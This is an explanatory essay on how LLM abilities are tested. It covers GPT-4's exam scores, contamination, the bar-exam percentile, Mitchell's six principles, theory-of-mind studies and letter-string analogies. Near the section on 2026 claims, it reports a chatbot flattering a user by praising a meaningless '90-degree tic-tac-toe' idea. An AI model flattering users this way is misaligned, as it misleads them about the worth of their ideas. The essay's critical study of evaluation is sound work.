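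| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces programming contests | rating 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

GPT-3.5 ran ChatGPT when Terwiesch tested it. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 in law and calculus but no better in essay-writing. GPT-4's results were also uneven in ways that would be very odd in a person. It beat 99% of applicants on the GRE's verbal section but finished near the bottom in English literature. It scored 60 on the AMC 12, a contest for older pupils, but only 30 on the AMC 10. If scores that are usually similar in people differ widely in a model, one high score is a poor guide to what else the model can do.

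In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 088*), Mitchell said that GPT-4 had done very well on everything except AP English, a more generous assessment than OpenAI's own figures supported.

### Mitchell's reworded question

Mitchell had already published her test of ChatGPT in February, about a month before GPT-4 came out. She took a question on which Terwiesch had given ChatGPT an A+ and put the same problem into a different story. The calculation about paintings, for instance, would be the same for a shop selling second-hand bicycles, so a student who could do one version could do the other. She reported in her July 2023 column for *Science* that ChatGPT's response to her version was "incoherent".

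Mitchell was testing for robustness, or whether ChatGPT would perform equally well when a question changed in ways that should not matter. When a student earns an A+, a teacher can infer that the student has grasped the concept and can use it elsewhere. ChatGPT earned an A+ on the original question but did not do as well on one version with a new story.

But this was one question put to one model, and chatbots choose their words partly at random. Terwiesch noticed that ChatGPT's wording varied when it answered the paintings question more than once. Suppose a model answers each version of a question correctly 70% of the time, so the wording makes no difference. It will still get the original right and the new version wrong in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of single comparisons. Ruling this out would require asking both versions many times. Mitchell also described the change in two slightly different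 ways. She told Rutt that she had kept exactly the same problem, but in *Science* she wrote of another question on the same concept, and that question might have been harder.

Terwiesch's own results are consistent with Mitchell's. The ore and cranberry questions both require finding a bottleneck, but ChatGPT's mark fell from A+ on the first to C on the second. The cranberry question is harder because it involves two kinds of berry, but ChatGPT's worst mistake was in calculating how much five docks can unload in an hour, which doesn't depend on the kind of berry.

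Mitchell tried something similar on GPT-4. Microsoft researchers had argued that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence, and one of their examples was a puzzle about stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Heaven (2023) recounts in *Large language models aren't people* that GPT-4 sensibly suggested laying the laptop flat on the eggs to make a firm surface for the next layer. Mitchell then asked it to stack a marshmallow, a toothpick, a full glass of water and a bowl of pudding. GPT-4 proposed standing the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the glass of water on the marshmallow, though it added that the stack might not be very stable.

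Her puzzle is harder than Microsoft's because it has nothing as flat and rigid as a laptop. Still, one reasonable solution is to rest the bowl on the glass and put the marshmallow and toothpick on top. A person might not find that solution, but would be very unlikely to balance a glass of water on a marshmallow. GPT-4's answer is good evidence that its grasp of everyday physics was patchy, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had just memorised an answer to Microsoft's puzzle.

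Researchers have since found in larger tests that LLMs are sensitive to wording. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 LLMs in which changing the order of the multiple-choice answers could affect their scores. This result is cleaner than the marshmallow example because reordering the answers doesn't change the question's difficulty.

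### Questions in the training data

In the *Science* column, Mitchell began with a different explanation for high scores, data contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Examiners assume that candidates have not seen the questions in advance, but an LLM's training data, drawn from a large part of the internet, may include both the questions and the answers.

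OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that the model had seen a minority of the exam problems in training. For each exam, it scored GPT-4 both with and without those problems and published the lower score. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

The dispute is over whether OpenAI could find all the copies of test questions in the training text. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) quote OpenAI's method for finding them in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training text. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training text. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy",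 and Mitchell repeated their criticism in her column.

Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words. If a website has copied a question and changed a name or number in every line, most strings of that length will contain a change, and the search will find nothing. Yet a model trained on the copy will have seen how to solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. They conceded that this would not fully solve the problem, because nobody has an objective rule for when two questions are too similar.

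The best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised answers came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 ten easy problems from before 2021 and ten recent ones. It solved all the old problems and none of the recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance that all ten problems it solved were old would have been 1 in 184,756.

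GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it regularly solved easy problems that Codeforces had published before 5 September of that year, but none from after 12 September. Harder problems are an unlikely explanation, because the difficulty of the contests would have had to change suddenly in that same week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without internet access.

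Mitchell stretched this evidence slightly. She cited the Codeforces finding and then wrote that OpenAI's "other benchmarks" might have suffered similar contamination. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces problems, and it had done very badly. The finding shows that GPT-4 could memorise solutions and did much worse without them, but not that any of OpenAI's published scores were too high.

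Narayanan and Kapoor could not separate old questions from new ones in the other exams, so nobody could repeat the experiment on them. They thought the bar exam was probably an exception, because outside collaborators had run it and seemed to have used new questions. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 took the July 2022 exam, ten months after its training data ended, so contamination is a poor explanation for its best-known exam score.

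### What an exam assumes about the candidate

Even a new question may be easier for an LLM than for a person. Narayanan and Kapoor describe memorisation as a spectrum. If a particular question wasn't in a model's training data, many similar ones probably were, so the model can get by with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. In their view, bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work.

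If contamination is defined this broadly, it is hard to tell from ordinary study. Law students are also allowed to prepare by working through hundreds of old questions, though an LLM can remember far more than any student. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compares GPT-4 to a candidate taking a closed-book exam with the books open.

Mitchell's deeper objection is that test designers rely on facts about people that may not hold for language models. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, told her he had given ChatGPT a vocabulary test that asked for the two most similar words in each list of five. It answered 38 of the 45 questions correctly, a score that would correspond to an IQ of 119 in a person. Mitchell replied that this was an ideal task for a program that had learned from so much text. A large vocabulary is a sign of general intelligence in people because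 the two tend to go together. She doubted that they do in language models, though someone would have to investigate that.

The same holds for the bar exam, which tests legal knowledge and the ability to apply it to short, tidy problems. A licensing board can leave other abilities untested, such as noticing that a client has left something out, because adults who have been through law school usually have them. Nobody had shown that GPT-4 had these abilities, and its score was no evidence either way. In *Science*, Mitchell added that language models can rely on shortcuts, as BERT did with the word "not" in its test, and that they had failed altered versions of tests of whether a child understands other people's beliefs.

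Her argument limits what a score means but doesn't make it worthless. If a lawyer wants to know whether GPT-4 can answer short questions about American contract law, its mark on such questions is directly relevant. It would be a mistake to conclude from that mark that GPT-4 is as good as a lawyer. Mitchell thought in 2023 that such models could usefully draft legal documents if a person checked them.

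### New exams and newer models

A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's article tried Mitchell's reworded question on GPT-4, a newer model than the one she had tested, and reported that it answered correctly every time. This is weak evidence, because the reader called the experiments brief, did not say how many trials there were and published no transcripts. Mitchell's version had also been online for some weeks, so GPT-4 could have seen it in training, though its training data mostly came from long before.

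It is still the right comparison, because it puts the same question to a better model. If the reader was correct, ChatGPT failed because of a weakness in GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had largely removed, at least for this question, within a few weeks of Mitchell's post. Her criticism of the A+ still holds, because the mark was a bad guide to what ChatGPT could do. A more general conclusion about LLMs would require testing several models on many questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cited her test as a sign of memorisation, wrote that "a more elaborate experiment along these lines would be valuable."

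When Rutt raised GPT-4's better scores, Mitchell said that outsiders could not check them because they had access only to a restricted version of the model through ChatGPT, not the one OpenAI had tested, and did not know exactly what was in the tests. OpenAI's report supports much of this. It gives no details of the training data, model size or training method, citing competition and safety. It also shows that OpenAI used different versions of GPT-4, from December 2022, February 2023 and March 2023, for different parts of the exams. Mitchell was questioning whether anyone should have relied on the scores, which could still be accurate. Martínez later reproduced one of them, GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam.

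Teachers could also set their own exams, which avoids the problem of leaked questions. The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his midterm and bet that no AI would get As on his exams before 2029. Scott Aaronson reports in *On overexcitable children* (2023) that GPT-4 got an A on the same exam three months later, even though its training data ended before Caplan made the exam public. Caplan admitted he had been wrong. His grade is more persuasive than most because he was a sceptic who had bet money against this result.

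*Equity in the Use of ChatGPT for the Classroom* (2024) also compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with students, using a home-made statistics exam that seven graduate students had taken in autumn 2022. GPT-3.5 came second from bottom and would have failed, while GPT-4 tied for the third-highest score. Seven students are too few for a precise ranking, but memorised questions can hardly explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5.

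Another economist got the opposite result. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, GPT-4 scored 4 points out of 90, and the older ChatGPT scored none. The examiner had turned his usual diagrams into equations to help the model, and he attributed all its errors to misunderstanding basic concepts. Since two economists gave the same model an A and 4%, the claim that GPT-4 can pass an economics exam means little unless it specifies the exam. Together, the two results fit Mitchell's view better than either does alone, because the model had made real progress, but a good mark on one exam did not predict its mark on the next.

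Some claims failed for simpler reasons. In 2023 a study with 15 authors, several of them professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that ChatGPT could complete the university's undergraduate curriculum in mathematics, computer science and electrical engineering with 100% accuracy. According to iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), three MIT students found "glaring problems" in the study that they thought had let ChatGPT cheat.

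### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's reported 90th percentile ranking on the bar exam is doubtful because the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez identified a likely source in charts from Illinois, which used to publish percentiles for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 had scored 298.

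Most people who take the bar exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the same score ranks much higher among February candidates. On a recent chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compares with people taking the exam for the first time. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, worked out its average and spread from official data, and calculated what share of the curve lay below GPT-4's score. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he left out everyone below the pass mark. If *F* is the share of first-timers who score below GPT-4 and *f* is the share who fail, its percentile among those who pass is

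(*F* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

With *F* at 62% and *f* at, say, 27%, this comes to 48%. GPT-4 drops in the ranking because everyone who failed scored below it.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom row shows a range because Martínez gives both figures in different places. All these percentiles are based on GPT-4's original marks. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200, but found problems in how the original researchers had graded the essays, for which it got 140 out of 200. GPT-4 also scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams, which would be consistent with weak essays. He also found that the multiple-choice score depends on the prompt, since GPT-4 did significantly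 better when given worked examples with reasoning than when given only the question.

The researchers who ran the exam, including the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* Martínez has the better case on the choice of comparison group. "Top 10% of test takers" suggests a comparison with candidates in general, and a group made up largely of people who have already failed doesn't represent them well.

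GPT-4 still almost certainly passed. Arizona's pass mark is 273, which ABA Journal calls high. GPT-4 had 158 points from the multiple-choice half and needed only 115 from its essays, so it would have failed only if the graders had overscored them by more than 25 points. Martínez himself describes the improvement over GPT-3.5 as impressive. Scoring about as well as a mid-ranking person who qualifies as a lawyer is still remarkable, but it is far short of beating nine candidates in ten.

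### Exam and contamination claims in 2026

Leaked questions can't explain the most impressive results of the past two years, such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model also couldn't have memorised a solution to the unit distance problem, because nobody had published one. Models may have learned useful methods from similar problems, as mathematicians do. LLMs can therefore do more than repeat answers they have seen, although it was reasonable to suspect that GPT-4 was only doing that when it solved programming problems in 2023.

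It is harder to tell from isolated chats whether changes in wording still mislead the newest models. *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) includes one in which Gary Smith proposes "90-degree tic-tac-toe", played on a grid rotated 90 degrees. A three-by-three grid looks the same after this rotation, but the chatbot called the idea an interesting concept and said that it changed the players' perspective, though it added that the play itself might stay the same. The exchange is better evidence that chatbots flatter their users than that they can no longer play a game once it is described differently.

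Contamination is still a serious problem for benchmarks, because their questions stay the same while companies keep collecting new training text. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, and companies used it to advertise their models' programming skills. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

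Mitchell had warned about this kind of contamination in 2023, and this time the company itself reported it. The faulty tests, which reject correct solutions, make a model look worse than it is, whereas her column lists only flaws that make a model look better. A score on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without checking the individual problems.

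## Mitchell's principles for testing machine abilities

Mitchell recommended several habits for testing machine abilities in her NeurIPS keynote, including checking benchmarks one problem at a time. She set them out as six principles in the written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and also published an article on them in *AI Magazine* in 2026.

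Mitchell credits Michael Frank, who studies how children develop, with the idea of borrowing methods from psychology. Babies can't explain what they know and may not think as adults do, so psychologists have had to invent other ways of finding out what they know. Frank proposed using the same methods on LLMs. In an April 2023 thread, Frank (2023) called many existing tests of LLMs' cognitive abilities "deeply flawed". Experimenters could not rerun the same version of ChatGPT with the same random choices, so he thought they should treat it as a "non-human subject". He wanted researchers to give several versions of each question and to systematically vary the idea behind it, as a teacher might to check that a child has understood a lesson. He proposed these rules for claims about LLMs without taking a position on what LLMs can do.

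### What a score is supposed to measure

A test has construct validity if it accurately measures the general ability it is named for. A benchmark for analogical reasoning has construct validity to the extent that systems with high scores also make good analogies elsewhere. Nobody can measure something as abstract as reasoning directly. As Anka Reuel explains in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a tester has to break it into measurable parts and then give evidence that the breakdown is right.

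That evidence may hold for people but not for machines. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that psychologists calibrated tests of intelligence and personality on human populations, and that researchers should develop separate tests for AI. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence. People had averaged 56% when psychologists first validated the tests. The models may be much better than people at handling emotions, or the tests may reward knowing what a sensible person would advise, which an LLM can learn from text.

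Mitchell thinks benchmark scores rarely predict how well a model will do in the real world. Besides contamination and shortcuts, she blames what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data without having the general ability the benchmark is meant to test. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested something similar about exams.

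People also learn from similar questions, so an experimenter who thinks a model is doing something shallower than people do has to show that its answers get worse as the questions become less like its training data. That is difficult when the company that made the model keeps the data secret.

### The six principles

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see machines as human. Mitchell compares photographs of a smiling baby, monkey and robot. The baby is probably happy, but a monkey makes that face when it is terrified, and the robot's motors are following a program. Before giving a machine a human exam, an experimenter should ask what the exam takes for granted about people.
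2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments. The experimenter lists other ways in which the subject could have got the right answers, then changes the test so that those ways no longer work. Mitchell considers this perhaps the most important principle, and the one that AI researchers most neglect.
3. Write new variations of the test items to check robustness, as Mitchell did with the Wharton question and, on a larger scale, with altered alphabets.
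4. Be curious about how the subject gets its answers. Many young children can count aloud before they know that the words stand for quantities, and psychologists have devised many tasks to find out what numbers mean to a child. With an LLM, an experimenter can ask for the rule it used, or examine the network.
5. Distinguish performance from competence. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later psychologists argued that they do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements. An experimenter should therefore remove demands that have nothing to do with the ability and see whether the subject still fails.
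6. Study the failures and publish negative results. If a model gets 88% of a test right, the other 12% may reveal more about how it works. Researchers found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer. They traced this to its training in predicting the next word.

### A horse and some puppets

Mitchell's best-known example of a control experiment involves Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music, answering by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him. But Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

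By 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had worked out how Hans was answering. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for a slight change of expression that told him when to stop tapping. Questioners made it without meaning to, and Pfungst couldn't suppress it even when he tried. Sending the trainer away had ruled out fraud by him, but not a cue that every questioner gave.

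Her other example took longer and ended less clearly. It began in 2007, when psychologists showed babies a puppet play in which a wooden circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up in one scene, and a square pushed it down in another. Almost all the babies then reached for the triangle. After running controls for simpler preferences, such as liking upward movement, the researchers concluded that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others.

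In 2012 another group, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top but not when the square pushed it down. They restaged the play with the bounce in different places. Babies preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, they chose the two puppets equally often. J. K. Hamlin, who had led the 2007 study, replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that Scarf's version had made it hard for babies to see that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper.

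Mitchell admires how each group in the baby studies looked for a simpler explanation of the last result and tested it, though she takes no side on what babies understand. She says that such exchanges are rare in AI, where conference reviewers dismiss replications as "incremental". The exchange about babies lasted 17 years, but companies replace their AI models within months, so a careful verdict on one model may arrive after everyone has stopped using it. Researchers can still give the improved test to its successors.

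### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

One such exchange did take place in AI, over whether LLMs have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Psychologists often test children for it with false-belief tasks. In one kind, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate. In another kind, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the child has to say where the owner will look for it.

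Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave LLMs 40 such tasks. In her July 2023 column, Mitchell reported that GPT-4 had solved nearly all of them, which Kosinski took as a sign that it had developed a theory of mind. But a program could solve the popcorn task by always repeating the label. The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the task so that the bag was transparent in one version and Sam could not read in another, and an older OpenAI model still answered that she expected chocolate.

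In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) turned Ullman's changes into a larger experiment. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the objects were on the containers instead of in them. Shapira and colleagues concluded that LLMs relied on "shallow heuristics". Mitchell cited their study as an example of the kind of controlled experiment Frank had asked for.

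GPT-4's two zeros are striking because it was consistently wrong, as if it were answering the familiar story. An older model in the GPT-3 family scored 66.7% with transparent containers, but it wasn't necessarily better at tracking beliefs, because a model that ignored beliefs and always gave the object's real location would get every one of those stories right. Shapira and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might fail because writers seldom tell stories in which nothing surprising happens, and because companies train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead them to treat every detail, including a misleading label, as important.

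Kosinski accepted some of the criticism and rebuilt his test. In the revised version of Kosinski (2023), *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief should be correct. For example, Sam might look in the bag or hear from a cousin what it contains. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four stories and asked two questions about each of the eight resulting stories. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve the task. Choosing at random between "popcorn" and "chocolate" would succeed once in 65,536 attempts on average.

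GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies. It solved 90% of those with mislabelled containers and 60% of those with moved objects, according to *LLMs Can Get Inside Your Head*. Kosinski also complained about his critics' sample, pointing out that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks (quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025).

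GPT-4 couldn't have scored 75% by always repeating the label, because that rule fails when Sam has looked in the bag. "Shallow heuristics" is therefore too dismissive a term for what GPT-4 was doing by the middle of 2023. But Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story didn't include a transparent bag, so his result doesn't refute Ullman's. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) again called for that control, along with stories that depart entirely from the usual pattern instead of just replacing the popcorn.

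### When the test hides an ability

A badly designed test can also make a model look worse than it is. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank of several fairly small language models. The probabilities the models assigned to sentences showed that they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the models did badly when Hu and Frank asked them to judge the grammar.

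In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found a larger example of misleading scores when they compared LLMs with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble with faux pas. In a typical faux pas story, a guest says that she likes every cake except apple pie, unaware that her hosts have baked one. Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and found that GPT-4 could make the right inference but was reluctant to commit to an answer. Meta's LLaMA2 had outscored people on faux pas, apparently because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story, so the raw scores made GPT-4 look worse than LLaMA2 even though GPT-4 was the better model.

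Stories written to expose models' errors have a similar weakness. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that such stories may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind. The warning carries weight because Ullman wrote the stories that started the criticism. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, for example, a model has to realise that Sam can see through it, which requires knowledge about plastic.

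Hu and colleagues think the two sides are often answering different questions. Kosinski asked whether a model gives the same answers as people, while his critics asked whether it reaches them in the same way. For example, an engineer could program a robot to pass psychologists' mirror test for self-recognition by touching its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that children pass the test by following the same rule.

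### Holding people to the same standard

Researchers' comparisons with people are often less rigorous than their tests of the models. Kosinski's six-year-olds had taken other researchers' tests, so we can't tell from his study how many of them would have answered all 16 questions correctly. Hu and colleagues write that Ullman's changes would "presumably be trivial for humans", which is probably true but is an assumption. Mitchell and her colleagues made a better comparison in their work on analogies by giving people the same altered problems as the models.

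Researchers have occasionally tested whether people use shortcuts too. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes an experiment by Sean Trott and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to measure how predictable each answer to a false-belief story was from the wording alone. If predictability accounted for people's answers, people might be relying on word patterns. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3's estimates accounted poorly for people's answers.

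People aren't perfect at these tests either. In *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, people averaged about 86% and the best version of GPT-4 about 75%. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. Applied to people, that rule could deny theory of mind to anyone who is bad at spotting a faux pas. A fairer rule would compare how much people's and models' scores drop when the same question is changed.

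Another long-standing complaint is that sceptics raise the bar whenever a machine clears it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess mattered less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue won, and cites Hofstadter, Mitchell's former supervisor, on this habit. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that better models prompt researchers to set a higher bar. In *ToMBench*, GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief task, which had been the standard test, but the paper argues that a model needs to be robust across many tasks.

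Researchers sometimes have to ask new questions because companies keep updating their models. Hu and colleagues warn that companies may train away a published failure without changing how the model handles anything else, and only a new question can show whether that has happened. But Mitchell doesn't say in her six principles when a model has passed enough variations, so a sceptic could keep asking for more. Researchers could answer this complaint by stating before the experiment which variations they will use and what human score they will count as a pass.

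### Games with an opponent

More recent tests require the model to act on its guesses about someone else. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was poor at choosing suitable actions in simulated social situations. Larger models have done much better. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in two strategy games. They collected the model data between August and October 2025.

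In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. A program played the employer for 150 rounds, adapting to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how far ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and beat the human average. A remembered story is little help in these games, because the opponent's moves depend on the player's.

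GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round in the inspection game, well below people. When Sohail and colleagues told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it averaged 27.8, about the same as people. The first score had therefore understated its ability, a risk Mitchell describes in her fifth principle. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with the new instructions, from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than guessing. Since accurate predictions can't explain that gain, a good payoff in this game isn't enough to show theory of mind.

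GPT-5's win at rock-paper-scissors needs a similar check, because people had three seconds to choose each move, while GPT-5 is built to reason before it answers. Giving people more time would show how much of its lead came from a better grasp of the opponent.

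## Letter-string analogies with altered alphabets

Mitchell and her colleagues ran their own comparisons of people and models using a kind of puzzle she has worked on since the 1980s. If the string *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? Most people answer *pqrt*, because the last letter of *abc* has moved one place along the alphabet. Few people prefer *pqrd*, although it also fits the example if the rule is to change the last letter to *d*.

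Hofstadter invented letter-string analogy puzzles to study how people see one situation as like another. A solver needs to know almost nothing except the order of the alphabet, so Hofstadter hoped the puzzles would show analogy-making in a fairly pure form.

### Copycat

Copycat, which Mitchell built with Hofstadter for her doctorate, solved the puzzles without a fixed procedure. It had a network of concepts, such as "successor", "last" and "opposite", with links between related ones. The program picked small routines, partly at random, to scan the strings and propose descriptions of them. One might detect that *b* follows *a*, another that *pqrs* is a run of neighbouring letters, and another that the *c* in *abc* plays the same role as the *s* in *pqrs*. A useful description made the concepts behind it more active, and active concepts released more routines to look for further examples.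 The program also tracked a number called the temperature, which was high when its descriptions fitted together badly. At a high temperature it chose almost at random, and as the temperature fell it settled on one reading of the puzzle.

Hofstadter and Mitchell were especially interested in what *xyz* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*, because *z* has no successor. Copycat often answered *xyd*. On some runs it produced *wyz*, by treating *xyz* as the mirror image of *abc*, so that "last" became "first" and "successor" became "predecessor". Hofstadter and Mitchell called this conceptual slippage and thought it central to analogy. Copycat's programmers had built the alphabet into it, and it couldn't have read a new one from instructions, as Mitchell later asked language models to do.

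### GPT-3 and the undergraduates

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem: word pairs, grids of digits, letter strings and short stories. Without special training for the tasks (a "zero-shot" test), GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of them, but people did better on the stories. On letter strings, it outscored the average of 57 undergraduates for most types of problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

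Their letter strings changed in six ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | *abcd* → *abcde* |
| Successor | *abcd* → *abce* |
| Predecessor | *bcde* → *acde* |
| Remove a repeated letter | *abbcd* → *abcd* |
| Fix the sequence | *abcwe* → *abcde* |
| Sort | *adcbe* → *abcde* |

The solver has to make the same change to another string. In the simplest problems, this string has the same form as the example, such as *ijkl*. Harder problems add a complication, such as pairing the letters (*iijjkkll*) or reversing them (*lkji*), and the hardest combine three.

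Mitchell objected within weeks. Hodel and West (2023) recount in *Response* that she published examples in which GPT-3 made mistakes unlike those of people. She also pointed out that the word "accuracy" wrongly implies that each puzzle has only one right answer. Several websites discuss Hofstadter's puzzles, and Webb and his colleagues acknowledged during peer review that GPT-3 might have trained on some of them.

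### Changing the order of the letters

One way round this problem is to change an assumption that nearly always holds in the training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, introduced the term "counterfactual task" for a familiar task changed in this way. In base 9, for example, 5 + 5 is 11. A model should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10 if it has learned a general method of addition, but worse if it has learned habits specific to base 10. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but did worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' ability was partly general and partly tied to familiar conditions.

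Damian Hodel and Jevin West, of the University of Washington, shuffled all 26 letters of the alphabet, printed the new order above each problem and lengthened the step between letters from one place to two. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 still did well when it had to remove a repeated letter or sort a string, perhaps because those tasks only require deleting or rearranging letters already given. Before testing any people, Hodel and West had shown Webb their examples, and he had expected people to find them much harder too.

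In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Martha Lewis, then at the University of Bristol, and Mitchell altered the alphabet more gradually. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and made two more from non-letter symbols.

If *b* and *u* swap places, the alphabet begins *aucde* and later runs *rstbvw*. If *aucd* changes to *auce*, then *rstb* should change to *rstv*, because *v* now follows *b*. A solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer *rstc*, and one that copies the change literally will answer *rste*. But when only two letters have moved, some strings, such as *ijkl*, have the same answer in both alphabets (*ijkm*), so a solver that ignored the new order would still get them right.

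Lewis and Mitchell gave simple problems of all six types to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people recruited online. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy hardly varied between alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell when letters were moved and fell sharply again when symbols replaced them. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, put the GPT models' accuracy in the ordinary alphabet at about 60%, so the models did worse than people even when the alphabet was unaltered.

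This result differs from that of the original study, in which GPT-3 beat the average student. GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies, but the people Lewis and Mitchell recruited did better than the undergraduates on simple problems. Whether a model "beats humans" on this test therefore depends on which humans take it. The change in each group's score between alphabets is better evidence, because it compares each group with itself.

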